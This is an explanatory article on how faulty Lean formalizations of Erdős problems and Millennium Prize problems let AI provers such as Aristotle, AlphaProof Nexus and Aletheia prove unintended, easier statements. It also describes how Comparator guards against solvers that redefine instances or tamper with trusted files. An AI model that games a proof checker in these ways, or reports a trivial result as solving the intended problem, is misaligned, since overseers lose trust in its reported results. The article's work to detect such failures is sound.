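```lean
-- before: G is given in advance
theorem erdos_274 (G) : (∃ covering of G, ...) ↔ answer(sorry)
-- after: the statement asks whether some G exists
theorem erdos_274 : (∃ G, ∃ covering of G, ...) ↔ answer(sorry)
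```

If the definition of the covering had been right and only the quantifier wrong, the answer False would have meant that no group has such a covering, which is the correct negative answer. The answer True would have meant that every group with more than one element has one, but ℤ/2 does not, because its only exact covering by more than one coset consists of two single-element cosets. If some other group did have a covering, a solver could have proved neither answer. The wrong quantifier would therefore have mattered only if the answer to Erdős's question was yes. With the wrong `Partition`, ℤ/6 had a "covering" and ℤ/2 did not, so neither answer could be proved.

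A careful reader of the theorem line can find the quantifier fault, because the informal question is about whether a group exists and the line takes the group as given. Mathlib's definition of `Partition` was correct and correctly named, but finding the other fault requires knowing what it means for subgroups.

In a finite group, cosets have different sizes exactly when their subgroups have different indices. But in an infinite group, every coset in a finite exact covering is as large as the whole group, so Erdős's question about sizes is interesting only for finite groups. For example, the integers split into the even numbers, the numbers 1 more than a multiple of 4 and the numbers 3 more than a multiple of 4. The indices are 2, 4 and 4, but all three sets are countably infinite. Google DeepMind's *Herzog–Schönheim conjecture*, which now uses `ExactCovering`, compares indices, so it is still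 meaningful for infinite groups.

### The Bateman–Horn constant

The Bateman–Horn conjecture concerns distinct, nonconstant, irreducible polynomials f₁, …, fₖ with integer coefficients, positive leading coefficients and degrees d₁, …, dₖ. Suppose that no prime divides the product f₁(n)⋯fₖ(n) for every n. The conjecture is that the number of positive integers n ≤ x for which all the values are prime grows like

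C / (d₁d₂⋯dₖ) · x / (log x)ᵏ, where C = ∏ₚ (1 − 1/p)⁻ᵏ (1 − ω(p)/p).

The product runs over all primes p, and ω(p) is the number of remainders of n modulo p for which p divides f₁(n)⋯fₖ(n).

The degrees matter because they affect the size of the values. Near a large number m, about one number in log m is prime. For n near 1,000, the value n² + 1 is near a million, where about one number in 14 is prime, compared with one in 7 near 1,000. In general log(n²) = 2 log n, so a quadratic polynomial takes half as many prime values as a linear one would, before the constant C adjusts for small primes. For example, n² + 1 is never divisible by 3, which makes it prime more often than a typical number of its size. Altogether, C is about 1.3728 for n² + 1.

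Kontorovich's Lean draft had C without the degrees. The table compares both formulas with the actual number of primes. The predictions replace x/log x with the integral of 1/log t from 2 to x, which grows at the same rate and is more accurate for x of this size.

| x | Values of n ≤ x with n² + 1 prime | Prediction with the degree | Prediction without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 112 | 121 | 242 |
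| 10,000 | 841 | 855 | 1,709 |
| 100,000 | 6,656 | 6,609 | 13,218 |
| 1,000,000 | 54,110 | 53,970 | 107,940 |

Comparing the Lean code with the English beside it would not have exposed the omission, because the comment on the theorem in Google DeepMind's *Bateman-Horn Conjecture*, the documentation of the draft, also leaves out the degrees. The name would not have exposed it either, since some mathematicians use "Bateman–Horn constant" for C alone and put the degrees elsewhere in the formula, while others include the degrees in the constant. The draft defined the constant as C alone, but its theorem multiplied that constant by x/(log x)ᵏ, which requires a constant that includes the degrees, so the resulting conjecture was wrong.

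Google DeepMind's *Fix*, the commit that corrected the file, changed `BatemanHornConstant` to divide by the product of the degrees and `IsIrreducibleWithPosLeading` to require a positive degree. The Lean text of the theorem line stayed the same, but these two changes altered its meaning.

The second change also involved a word with two meanings. Whether a polynomial satisfies Lean's `Irreducible` depends on which coefficients are allowed, and the draft used integer coefficients. The constant polynomial 7 is irreducible over the integers because 7 is prime, but not over the rationals, where it has the inverse 1/7, because the definition of "irreducible" excludes invertible elements.

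Paul Lezeau, a maintainer of the repository, suggested in Firsching's thread that someone prove Schinzel's hypothesis from the Bateman–Horn conjecture, since proofs of this kind often reveal errors. Schinzel's hypothesis is that such polynomials are simultaneously prime for infinitely many n. The proof would not have revealed this error, because it requires only that the constant be positive, and a constant twice the correct value is still positive.

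The corrected file still mishandled the infinite product. For n² + 1, the factor at a prime p is p/(p − 1), which is above 1, if p leaves remainder 3 on division by 4, and (p − 2)/(p − 1), which is below 1, if p leaves remainder 1. The product of the factors above 1 diverges to infinity, and the product of those below 1 is 0. The combined product converges if the primes are taken in increasing order, but not in every order. *The Bateman–Horn Conjecture*, a survey, describes this convergence as hard to see. Mathlib's `∏'` requires the same limit in every order, so here it returns its default value of 1, and the corrected constant for n² + 1 is 1/2 instead of about 0.686.

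This makes the formal conjecture false, however the primes are distributed. For n > 1, n² + 1 can be prime only if n is even, and writing n = 2m turns it into 4m² + 1. The number of n up to x that make n² + 1 prime is therefore one more than the number of m up to x/2 that make 4m² + 1 prime. Lean's product is also 1 for 4m² + 1, by the same argument, so the formal statement predicts about x/(2 log x) for the first count and x/(4 log x) for the second, even though they differ by only one. The intended constant avoids the contradiction because its factor at p = 2 is 1 for n² + 1 and 2 for 4m² + 1.

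Defining C as the limit, as N grows, of the product over primes up to N would fix this. The order of the factors does not matter for linear polynomials, so familiar cases such as twin primes would not have exposed this error either.

### Three meanings of density

Unlike Problem 274, where the Lean version misstated a clear mathematical question, Problem 741 was not fully specified in the question itself. *Problem #741*, a copy of the Erdős Problems entry from January 2026, starts with a set A of natural numbers such that A + A, the set of all sums of two members of A, has positive density. Can one always split A into two disjoint sets A₁ and A₂ so that A₁ + A₁ and A₂ + A₂ both have positive density?

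The density of a set is the proportion of the numbers up to N that belong to it, for large N. That proportion may not approach a limit. One example is the set of numbers with an odd number of decimal digits: 1 to 9, 100 to 999, 10,000 to 99,999 and so on. Up to 999, the set contains 909 numbers, or 91%. The next member is 10,000, so up to 9,999 the proportion is 9%. It keeps swinging between values near 10/11 and 1/11.

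Mathematicians use three main definitions:

- The **natural density** is the limit of the proportion, if there is one. The even numbers have natural density 1/2, and the set above has none.
- The **upper density** is the limit superior, the highest level to which the proportion keeps returning. For the set above it is 10/11.
- The **lower density** is the limit inferior, the lowest such level, here 1/11.

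Positive natural density implies positive lower density, which implies positive upper density. Neither converse is true. If the blocks and gaps in the example grew fast enough, the set would have upper density 1 and lower density 0.

These implications do not carry over to Problem 741, because density appears in both the hypothesis and the goal. Changing "natural" to "upper" makes the problem harder by allowing more sets A, but also easier by weakening the condition on A₁ and A₂. An answer for one kind of density therefore need not settle the question for another.

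The answers differ. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus disproved the statement for natural density and proved it for upper density, and Adamczewski and Bloom describe the lower-density version as still open. Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 741* lists all three versions in Lean and has "True" in the answer slot for lower density. But it credits nobody with a proof, and the "True" does not show that one exists, since the theorem below it can still end in `sorry`. Bloom runs the Erdős Problems site, so his account seems more reliable.

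The proof for upper density also shows why the natural-density version fails. Let A be a counterexample for natural density. Then A + A has positive upper density too, so we can split A into A₁ and A₂ whose sumsets both have positive upper density. If both sumsets had natural densities, these would equal their upper densities and be positive, so A would not be a counterexample. At least one of the sumsets therefore has no natural density. The disproof depends on this missing limit, which is probably not what Stefan Burr and Erdős had in mind when they posed the problem.

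Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026) report in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* that the informal wording changed to "upper density" after their system settled the natural-density version. The same happened with Problem 125. Let A be the set of numbers that use only the digits 0 and 1 in base 3, and B the set that use only 0 and 1 in base 4. The question there is whether A + B has positive density. Below N, A has roughly N^0.63 members and B roughly N^0.5, which gives about N^1.13 pairs, enough for the sums to make up a positive share of the numbers below N if not too many of them coincide.

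After the system answered this for natural density, the wording changed to "lower density", and the system proved that the lower density is 0. The new result implies the old one, because a set with lower density 0 cannot have positive natural density. The two results on Problem 741 are not related in this way.

Mathematicians in this field often have to choose which definition of a term to use. Erdős asked whether every dense set of positive integers contains all the sums b + c for some infinite sets B and C, with b in B and c in C. The journal's introduction to Host's *A short proof of a conjecture of Erdős* (2019) points out that one must first decide what "dense" means. One option is upper Banach density, which measures the proportion of integers that belong to the set in long intervals anywhere on the number line. A set made of ever longer blocks of consecutive integers, separated by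 enormous gaps, can have upper Banach density 1 and upper density 0.

When Adamczewski and Bloom came to a problem that had several candidate questions, such as Problem 138, 208 or 812, Bloom picked the question that best captured the spirit of the problem, which was usually the hardest one.

### Subgraphs and functions

A graph consists of vertices, some of which are joined by edges. A subgraph keeps some of the vertices and some of the edges between them, and it is induced if it keeps every edge between the vertices it keeps. Graph theorists often write "subgraph" for both and rely on the context.

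Problem 128 asks whether a graph with n vertices must contain a triangle if every induced subgraph on at least half of the vertices has more than n²/50 edges. The number 50 comes from a triangle-free graph that only just fails the condition. Its vertices form five equal groups arranged in a ring, with an edge between two vertices if their groups are neighbours. Two groups that are not neighbours, together with half of a third group that borders just one of them, make up half of the vertices. The only edges among these join the n/10 vertices in the half group to the n/5 vertices in the group it borders, so there are exactly n²/50.

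Without the word "induced", the statement is vacuously true. Every graph has a subgraph with all its vertices and no edges, so no graph satisfies the hypothesis. According to *Formal Conjectures*, Erdős wrote "induced subgraph" in a 1993 paper, but the Erdős Problems site had only "subgraph", and the Lean version needed correcting. Three more pull requests dealt with a quantifier and an inequality in the same statement.

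The distinction between subgraphs and induced subgraphs does not always matter. Problem 918 asks for a graph with ℵ₂ vertices that needs ℵ₂ colours to give joined vertices different colours, while every subgraph with ℵ₁ vertices needs at most countably many (ℵ₀). Here ℵ₀, ℵ₁ and ℵ₂ are the three smallest infinite cardinals, in increasing order. Deleting edges never increases the number of colours needed, so the question is the same with either definition.

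The draft in Lean, however, required exactly ℵ₀ colours, which makes both versions trivial because no graph meets the requirement. For ordinary subgraphs, one can again delete every edge, leaving a subgraph that needs only one colour. For induced subgraphs, if any ℵ₁ vertices are coloured with countably many colours, some colour must appear on ℵ₁ of them. No two of those are joined, so they form an induced subgraph that needs only one colour. Replacing "subgraph" with "induced subgraph", the right repair for Problem 128, would therefore not have helped here.

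The word "function" can be ambiguous in a similar way. Problem 57 on Ben Green's list of open problems asks whether two spaces of functions on a commutative group are the same. Tsoukalas and colleagues' system solved the problem for real-valued functions, but Green told the team that he had meant complex-valued ones. The system could not settle that version at first. Numerical experiments then suggested a counterexample on ℤ/3, a group with three elements, and the system proved that it works.

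## Apparent AI solutions traced to the formal statement

Since late 2025, AI systems have produced Lean proofs for a growing number of Erdős problems, but some of those proofs settled a different question from the one intended. The best-documented cases are Problems 480, 124, 728 and 918. In all four, the error was in the theorem statement or the English text it was based on, not in a supporting definition.

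The first three involve Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic that writes proofs in Lean. According to *Formal Conjectures*, it reached gold-medal level on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad problems.

### Problem 480: the wrong term of a sequence

Take an infinite sequence x₁, x₂, x₃, … of numbers between 0 and 1. The terms cannot all stay far apart, and Problem 480 asks how close some of them must come. It compares terms that are n places apart and measures the distance between them in units of 1/n. The conjecture, due to Newman, is that

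inf over n of lim inf as m → ∞ of n · |xₘ₊ₙ − xₘ| ≤ 1/√5 ≈ 0.447.

The limit inferior gives the lowest recurring value as m grows, and the infimum then minimizes over n. *Problem #480*, a copy of the Erdős Problems entry, credits Chung and Graham with a 1984 proof that lowers the bound to about 0.394. The intended question had therefore already been settled when Aristotle worked on the Lean version.

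The theorem in Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 480* looks like this in outline:

```lean
theorem erdos_480 :
  (∀ x : ℕ → ℝ, (∀ n, x n ∈ Set.Icc 0 1) →      -- for every sequence in [0, 1],
    {(m, n) | m ≠ 0 ∧                            -- infinitely many pairs satisfy
      |x (m + n) - x n| ≤ 1 / (√5 * n)}.Infinite) ↔ True
```

The second term in the difference should be `x m`. With `x n`, the two terms are m places apart, and the permitted distance depends on the earlier term's position in the sequence. The English comment contains the same error, so the error may have started there. Another theorem in the file, about Chung and Graham's sharper bound, uses `x m`.

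The slip makes the statement easy to prove. If only finitely many pairs satisfied the inequality, then from some point on every xₙ would be more than 1/(√5n) away from all later terms. Intervals of length 1/(√5n) centred on these xₙ would not overlap, because the distance between any two centres would be greater than the length of the longer interval. But the intervals would all have to fit between −1 and 2, which is impossible because 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ⋯ diverges and so their lengths add up to infinity. The argument works for any positive constant in place of 1/√5, whereas Newman's conjecture is entirely about the size of that constant.

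The mathematical physicist John Baez gave the public account of what happened in a correction to an earlier post about AI and Erdős problems. Harmonic was advertising solutions to "multiple open Erdos problems" on its news page, and Baez wrote that Aristotle had found a trivial proof for Problem 480 by exploiting an error in the formalization. He does not identify the error. The wrong term would explain the trivial proof. A missing `m ≠ 0` would also explain it, if contributors added that clause afterwards, because m = 0 makes the difference 0 for every n. In either case the error was in the theorem line, since the file defines no concepts of its own.

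Changing only `x n` to `x m` would create a new fault. At n = 0 the difference becomes |xₘ − xₘ| = 0, and Lean evaluates 1/(√5 · 0) to 0 by default, so every pair (m, 0) would satisfy the inequality. The corrected line also has to exclude n = 0.

### Problem 124: the easier of two questions

A number whose base-d digits are all 0 or 1 is a sum of distinct powers of d. Problem 124 is about adding one such number for each of several bases d, all at least 3. If the fractions 1/(d − 1) for these bases add up to at least 1, can every sufficiently large integer be written as such a sum? The bases 3, 4 and 7 just meet the condition, because 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1.

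Erdős published two versions. The version in a 1996 paper with Burr, Graham and Li allows only the powers dᵏ, dᵏ⁺¹ and so on, for some fixed k ≥ 1, and requires the bases to have no common factor. The version in two problem collections from 1997 also allows d⁰ = 1.

That extra 1 for each base makes a short proof possible. The proof lists the powers of all the bases in increasing order, keeping repeats. For 3, 4 and 7 the list begins 1, 1, 1, 3, 4, 7, 9, 16, 27. By Brown's criterion, every positive integer is a sum of different entries if the list starts with 1 and no entry exceeds the sum of the earlier ones by more than 1. If x is the next entry, the powers of each base d already listed add up to (dᵉ − 1)/(d − 1), where dᵉ is the first power of d not yet listed. Since dᵉ is at least x, the sum over all the bases is at least x − 1 times the sum of the fractions 1/(d − 1). Those fractions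 add up to at least 1, so the earlier entries add up to at least x − 1, as the criterion requires.

The argument cannot start without the 1s. For k = 1 and the same bases, the list begins 3, 4, 7, 9, 16, and no selection of entries adds up to 5, 8 or 15. A proof has to show that such gaps eventually stop.

Boris Alexeev gave the repository's formalization to Aristotle, which returned a Lean proof of the 1997 version. The result was announced on the Lean community's chat server on 30 November 2025, in a thread archived as Nguyễn (2025), *Erdos 124 AI Solution*. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician and prominent Lean user, replied that somebody familiar with the problem should first confirm the formal statement, which seemed to have an issue. Less than three hours later, Bloom answered that the proof was correct and that Erdős had asked this question in at least one source, but that it was the easier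 of the two versions. The proof did not appear to help with the harder one. Bloom thought the solved version was about as difficult as a competition problem and doubted that anyone had seriously tried it before.

The mismatch therefore came from the source. Bloom speculated that Erdős had the harder version in mind in 1997 and misstated it, but added that the 1996 paper does not mention the easy argument, which is weak evidence that its authors overlooked it.

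Buzzard was also right to suspect the Lean text. *Formal Conjectures* confirms that the statement originally had an unintended extra hypothesis, so Aristotle could have proved less than the 1997 question asks. However, Aristotle's proof never used the hypothesis, so the same proof works without it.

Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 124* now has a separate theorem for each version. It credits Alexeev and Aristotle with proving the first and names no one for the second. Both theorems use a supporting definition, `sumsOfDistinctPowers d k`, for the sums of distinct powers of d with exponent k or higher. The first sets k to 0, and the second covers every nonzero k. This design is sensible because the theorem line shows the lowest exponent, which makes the difference between an easy exercise and a research problem. If the exponent were fixed inside the definition, someone reading only the theorem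 line would not see it.

### Problem 728: a missing upper bound

Problem 728 asks how far a + b can exceed n when a! · b! divides n! · (a + b − n)!. Both a and b must be larger than εn, where ε is a small positive number. The site's wording required a + b > n + C log n, and the first Lean version copied this faithfully. In that version, a solver had to prove that for all positive real numbers ε and C, some natural numbers a, b and n, with n > 0, meet all of these conditions.

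For ε below 1, one can take a = b = n with n large. Both sides of the divisibility condition are then n! · n!, and a + b exceeds n by n, which is more than C log n. For larger ε, one can take n = 1, a = k and b = k + 1 with k above ε. The quotient (2k)!/(k!(k + 1)!) is a Catalan number and therefore an integer, and the last condition holds because log 1 = 0. These choices prove the Lean statement for every ε and C.

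The question is interesting only when a + b − n is about as small as log n. This scale comes from an older result of Erdős that if a! · b! divides n! alone, then a + b is less than n + O(log n). *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (Sothanaphan, 2026) cites this result as background. It follows from counting powers of 2. The exponent of 2 in m! is m minus the number of 1s in the binary form of m. Divisibility therefore forces a + b − n to be at most the total number of 1s in the binary forms of a and b, and each has at most about log₂ n of them.

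The corrected theorem in Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 728* adds a second constant C′ > C and requires C log n < a + b − n < C′ log n, for all sufficiently small ε. Some choices of constants still have easy answers. For ε = 0.01, C = 1 and C′ = 2, n = b = 100 and a = 5 work because both sides of the divisibility condition are 100! · 5!. But the theorem covers every positive C and C′ with C′ > C, including a C′ smaller than ε. Setting b = n then fails, because a would have to be above εn and below C′ log n, which is less than εn.

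Kevin Barreto used OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro together with Aristotle to prove the corrected version, which Sothanaphan describes as the first Erdős problem regarded as fully resolved by AI without human help. The result is stronger than the Lean theorem requires. It shows that for any 0 < C₁ < C₂ there are infinitely many solutions with b = n/2, a close to n/2, and a + b − n between C₁ log n and C₂ log n, so it does not rely on the easy choice b = n.

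With n = 2m and k = a + b − n, the divisibility condition is equivalent to (m + k choose k) dividing (2m choose m). This always holds for k = 1, which is the Catalan fact again. The hard case is when k grows like log n. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* relates the proof to earlier work on (2m choose m). That work generally relies on Kummer's theorem, by which the exponent of a prime p in (2m choose m) is the number of carries when adding m to itself in base p.

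*Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026), which Barreto co-wrote, adds that the argument closely follows earlier human ones and seems to be inspired by Carl Pomerance's work. This limits the argument's novelty but does not affect the formal statement, which appears to match the spirit of Erdős's question, according to Google DeepMind's file.

The missing bound was a fault in the source text. The Lean line reproduced it, and no supporting definition was involved.

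### Problem 918: two trivial answers

An internal Google DeepMind draft of Problem 918 wrongly required that subgraphs with ℵ₁ vertices need exactly ℵ₀ colours, which made the answer trivially "no". The problem never led to a public claim.

Commenters on the Erdős Problems site found the trivial answer for ordinary subgraphs, and AlphaProof independently found it for induced subgraphs, the reading used in the draft. Erdős and Hajnal's 1968 paper includes both "induced" and "at most ℵ₀", while Erdős's 1969 paper includes neither. According to *Formal Conjectures*, contributors understood the ambiguity only after these answers appeared.

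The corrected wording in Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 918* uses "at most ℵ₀" in two questions. The second concerns a graph with ℵ_ω₊₁ vertices that needs ℵ₁ colours, while every subgraph with ℵ_ω vertices needs at most ℵ₀ colours. Here ℵ_ω is the first cardinal larger than all of ℵ₀, ℵ₁, ℵ₂ and so on, and ℵ_ω₊₁ is the next cardinal.

"Exactly ℵ₀" would have ruined this question too, but for induced subgraphs the argument used for ℵ₁ does not carry over. A set of ℵ_ω vertices can be split into countably many smaller sets of sizes ℵ₀, ℵ₁, ℵ₂ and so on, so no single colour has to appear on ℵ_ω vertices. However, if the whole graph is coloured with its ℵ₁ colours, some colour appears on ℵ_ω₊₁ vertices, and any ℵ_ω of those form an induced subgraph that needs only one colour.

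### The AlphaProof Nexus sweep

Individual announcements do not show how many attempts failed. Tsoukalas and colleagues ran AlphaProof Nexus on all 353 statements of open Erdős problems that were in Formal Conjectures at the time. In this system, several copies of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro work on a Lean file. They revise partial proofs using the compiler's error messages, pass smaller goals to AlphaProof, and draw on a shared pool of earlier attempts ranked by other models. A run ended after 3,000 rounds if it had found no proof.

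It resolved nine of the 353 statements, or 2.5%, for a few hundred dollars per problem. After each success, experts on the team checked that the Lean statement matched the original conjecture.

The team also had Gemini translate 492 open questions from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences into Lean. Before attempting a conjecture, the system had to prove that the formal definition gave the first few terms of the sequence. A manual review judged 44 of the conjectures it proved (9% of the 492) to be both correctly formalized and previously unproved. Because people had removed proofs of wrong statements from both counts, neither the nine nor the 44 measures how many misformalized statements the system proved.

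Tsoukalas and colleagues call their agents powerful tools for detecting misformalizations and mention finding several in the literature. Their two Erdős examples are Problem 125 and the first part of Problem 741, where the fault was not specifying what "density" meant.

Adamczewski and Bloom point out that the nine statements left after the experts' checks belong to seven problems, and they count only four of the seven as unambiguously resolved.

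| Problem | What AlphaProof Nexus settled | Status according to Adamczewski and Bloom |
|---|---|---|
| 26 | A weaker variant posed by Tenenbaum, which it disproved | Resolved, since the disproof also refutes Erdős's stronger statement |
| 125 | The sumset has lower density 0 | Resolved |
| 152 | If all pairwise sums from a large finite set A are different, A + A has many isolated points | Resolved |
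| 846 | A question about infinite sets of points and how many of them avoid having three on a line | Resolved |
| 741 | Both parts | Marked as solved, but part (i) depends on the meaning of "density" |
| 12 | Two of three parts | Open |
| 138 | A variant, also posed by Erdős, on the gaps between successive van der Waerden numbers | Open |

The Lean statements for Problems 12 and 138 may be faithful, but they formalize only parts or variants of those problems. A headline that counts solved statements makes it look as if the whole problems were solved.

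### Aletheia: correct answers to unintended questions

The largest published count of such mismatches comes from a study that did not use Lean. In December 2025 Feng and colleagues ran Aletheia, a Google DeepMind research agent that writes proofs in ordinary mathematical language, on the 700 Erdős problems then marked as open. Aletheia's own verifier kept 212 answers as potentially correct. Human graders could give a definite verdict on 200 of them:

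- 137 were fundamentally flawed.
- 50 were technically correct but did not address the question Erdős intended.
- 13 were correct and addressed the intended question.

Of the 63 correct answers, 50 (79%) did not address the intended problem. Eight of the other 13 were for problems that already had solutions in the literature. The remaining five appeared to be new, although three of them solved only part of a problem.

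Some of the 50 mismatches came from mistakes or omissions on the website or in Erdős's papers, but most came from terms with more than one accepted meaning, because nobody had given Aletheia the site's conventions. One such term was "convolution". The additive convolution of f and g at 6 is the sum of f(a)g(b) over pairs of positive integers with a + b = 6, while the Dirichlet convolution uses pairs with ab = 6. If f and g are always 1, the additive convolution gives 5 and the Dirichlet convolution gives 4.

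In Lean, a supporting definition would have to specify which convolution is meant, and choosing the wrong one would cause the kind of error that `Partition` caused in Problem 274. The Aletheia count suggests that misreading terms is a common way to get an easy answer. It doesn't measure how often Lean definitions are wrong, because formalizers can check the site's conventions and consult reviewers, and Aletheia could do neither.

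Problem 75 took Feng and colleagues longer to diagnose. The problem is to find a graph that needs ℵ₁ colours and in which, for every ε > 0, every sufficiently large finite subgraph with n vertices contains an independent set (vertices with no two joined) of size more than n^(1−ε). Aletheia solved this using a theorem Chris Lambie-Hanson published in 2020. Another internal model answered a stronger question, in which the independent set must contain a fixed fraction of the n vertices. Its proof, as repaired by humans, assumes the continuum hypothesis.

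The stronger proof uses a graph whose vertices are pairs (x, y) with x < y from a very large ordered set, where (x, y) is joined to (y, z). Unjoined vertices in a finite subgraph with n vertices can be found by putting each number that occurs in its pairs into one of two boxes at random, then keeping the pairs with x in the first box and y in the second. No two of these pairs are joined, because the number they share would have to be in both boxes. Each pair is kept with probability 1/4, so some choice of boxes keeps at least n/4 of them.

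External experts then pointed out that the graph should also have only ℵ₁ vertices, but the graph of pairs has more, 2^ℵ₁. The Erdős Problems site had accurately copied the question from a 1995 paper by Erdős that left out this condition. Another of his 1995 papers and the original 1982 paper included it. Comparing the site's version with its source would therefore not have revealed the omission.

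### Where the faults lay

Problem 480 fits the label "bad formalization" well, but Problems 124, 728 and 918, which are sometimes grouped with it, do not. The Lean text for 124 and 728 followed the English closely enough to reproduce its defects, and the draft of 918 followed an ambiguous source. In all four, a mathematician who knew the intended question could have found the fault by reading the theorem line, without opening a supporting definition.

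This does not mean that definition errors are rare. `HasOddCoeffs`, `HasPolynomialGrowth` and the covering in Problem 274 all had them, although nobody appears to have announced an AI solution that relied on one. A case becomes public only if a system proves something, somebody announces or examines the proof, and an expert then compares the statement with the intended problem. Suspiciously short proofs, like the one for Problem 124, attract this scrutiny most easily.

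A wrong definition can escape notice if the statement remains hard. The missing degrees in the Bateman–Horn draft doubled the predicted number of primes of the form n² + 1, but refuting the prediction by counting those primes would mean solving a famously difficult problem. AlphaProof Nexus failed to resolve 344 Erdős statements, which makes them less likely to contain a fault that allows a quick proof or disproof. The failures are much weaker evidence against faults that replace one hard question with another. If a system did solve a statement with that kind of fault, the proof could be long and original, and readers might take its difficulty as a sign that it had answered the right question.

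Some of the most prominent results of 2026 concerned problems that had already been formally stated. *Formal Conjectures* reports that its repository already contained statements of the Jacobian conjecture and of the Hopf problem, about complex structures on the six-dimensional sphere, when mathematicians announced their solutions. OpenAI used the repository's existing statement for its result on the Navier–Stokes equations with an external force. Nobody could have shaped these statements to suit the proofs, though the statements could still contain mistakes.

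| Location of the fault | Case | What was wrong | What became of the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supporting definition | None of these cases | – | – |
| Theorem line | Problem 480 | Probably `x n` in place of `x m` | The proof was trivial, and the intended result dates from 1984 |
| Theorem line | Problem 124 | An unintended extra hypothesis | The proof stands, because it does not use the hypothesis |
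| Source text | Problem 124 | The 1997 wording permits the power d⁰ = 1 | Aristotle has credit for the easier version only |
| Source text | Problem 728 | No upper bound on a + b − n | GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle proved the corrected version |
| Source text | Problem 918 | "Exactly ℵ₀" in place of "at most ℵ₀" | Google DeepMind corrected its draft, and there was no public claim |
| Source text | Problem 75, not in Lean | No limit on the number of vertices | Feng and colleagues left it out of their 13 successes |
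| Unspecified term in the source | Problems 125 and 741 | "Density" has several meanings | The site chose a meaning, and AlphaProof Nexus settled that version too |

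## What a proof checker guarantees about definitions

A valid Lean proof can rest on a wrong definition if the solver changed the definition or if it was already wrong in the problem file. Software can catch a change by comparing the solver's file with a trusted copy, but it cannot catch an error in the trusted copy.

If a solver deleted the condition on sums from `IsSumDistinctSet`, a definition used to state Erdős Problem 1, the kernel would accept the short disproof that this change allows. Anyone who has the original definition could spot the change. But if Google DeepMind's own file had lacked the condition, the two files would match, and comparing them would not expose the error.

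### How Comparator works

A solver can also change a definition without visibly editing it. In a Lean file, the solver can give a familiar symbol a new meaning or supply a new instance, which is the record Lean uses to determine what an operation such as + means for a given type. *Formal Conjectures* mentions redefined instances as one way a model could pass the kernel's check without proving the intended statement. To guard against this, the project uses two standalone tools, SafeVerify and Comparator, and inspects solutions by hand.

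Comparator comes from the Lean FRO, the organisation that develops Lean. Its documentation, Reservoir's *Comparator*, describes two files. Whoever sets the problem writes `Challenge`, which states the theorem with `sorry` in place of a proof. The solver writes `Solution`, which contains the same theorem with a proof. Comparator then does the following:

1. It compiles each file in a sandbox, which limits what the code can do to the rest of the computer, and exports the result as data.
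2. It finds every declaration that the statement in `Challenge` uses, directly or through other definitions, and checks that `Solution` has the same ones.
3. It checks that the proof uses only permitted axioms.
4. It runs the contents of `Solution` through the kernel again.

Step 2 protects the definitions. Lean replaces all notation with the definitions behind it before Comparator makes the comparison, so a symbol that disguises a different definition shows up as a mismatch.

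In January 2026, Comparator required the two theorems to be identical once Lean had processed them, according to a discussion in the Zulip Chat Archive (2026), the record of the Lean community's chat server. If a solver replaced `N ≠ 0` in Problem 1 with the equivalent `0 < N`, Comparator would reject the submission. This can be inconvenient, but it means that Comparator never has to determine whether two different statements have the same meaning.

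Solvers can still add their own definitions for use inside the proof. Comparator has nothing to compare these with and doesn't need to, because a badly chosen auxiliary definition may make the proof fail but cannot change what the theorem states.

Adamczewski and Bloom use Comparator in their test of AI systems on open Erdős problems. Each system works in a container where it can edit anything, including its own copy of Mathlib. Only its Lean source goes on to a second container with a clean copy, so changes to the first copy don't affect the check. The trusted files also need protection. Reservoir's documentation warns against compiling the solver's file before running Comparator, because the code could secretly alter `Challenge`. A tampered download of Mathlib could also contain different definitions.

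Comparator requires definitions to match, with one exception. When a problem calls for an answer, the solver fills in a definition that `Challenge` leaves open, so Comparator has nothing to compare it with. In Reservoir's example, a solver asked whether the Riemann hypothesis is true could answer with the hypothesis itself, so somebody still has to look at the answer. Formal Conjectures has reduced the need for this check by stating yes-or-no questions directly, so that the solver proves either the claim or its negation.

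### When the trusted copy is wrong

Lean's manual lists the assumptions that remain after Comparator has accepted a proof. One is that the trusted file contains "no human error or misleading presentation of the theorem statement". Bugs in the kernel are a separate risk, which Comparator can reduce by running several independently written kernels. Adamczewski and Bloom's list of what remains trusted includes the kernel, Comparator and its sandbox. It should also include their 68 statements, since a wrong definition in one could produce a false success, just as a kernel bug could.

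Comparator's strictness can work against a careful solver. If `Challenge` omitted the condition on sums in Problem 1 and the solver restored it, Comparator would reject the corrected file, but it would accept a file that exploited the omission.

This kind of error affected a collection of Lean statements of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each. The collection comes from LeanDojo, a project on AI and theorem proving. In the Zulip Chat Archive, the collection's author described the main Navier–Stokes statement as "fully formalized". In January 2026, Tomas Skrivan examined the statement in a thread archived as Freeman (2026), *Budden's claims about Navier Stokes*, and found two faults.

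Both involved the structure that defined a smooth solution. It stored the time T up to which the solution lasts as a real number, but the existence statement required T to be infinite, so no solution could qualify. It also stored the region in which the equations hold and suggested a value for it, but a solver could replace that value with the empty set, where the equations hold automatically. Any solution could then "continue" to a later time, so no solution could break down. Mirek Olšák posted short Lean proofs that smooth solutions never exist and never break down. Nothing in either proof would have made Comparator reject it with LeanDojo's file as `Challenge`.

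LeanDojo closed the empty-region loophole in April 2026, according to Reservoir's *Millennium Prize Problems in Lean 4*, the collection's documentation. A review in September found further errors, including one in the definition of NP, the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can quickly check a proposed proof of "yes". The definition encoded these proofs wrongly and put every yes-or-no problem in NP, even those no computer can solve. The statement P ≠ NP would have read correctly, but it would have been easy to prove, because P contains only problems that a computer can solve.

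The formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, which concerns shapes defined by polynomial equations, was vacuous. Its definition required a shape's points to match a certain collection of maps one to one and to fit inside an ordinary projective space. A shape with even one point has more of these maps than projective space has points. Kevin Buzzard contributed a Lean proof that only shapes without points met the definition.

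A trusted copy of the theorem and its definitions is also useless if it comes from the solver. Someone faced with thousands of lines of AI-written Lean might have a program extract them into a `Challenge` file. That file would then match the solver's automatically, whatever the definitions meant. A contributor in the Zulip Chat Archive called this "an easy trap".

### Definitions written before the proof

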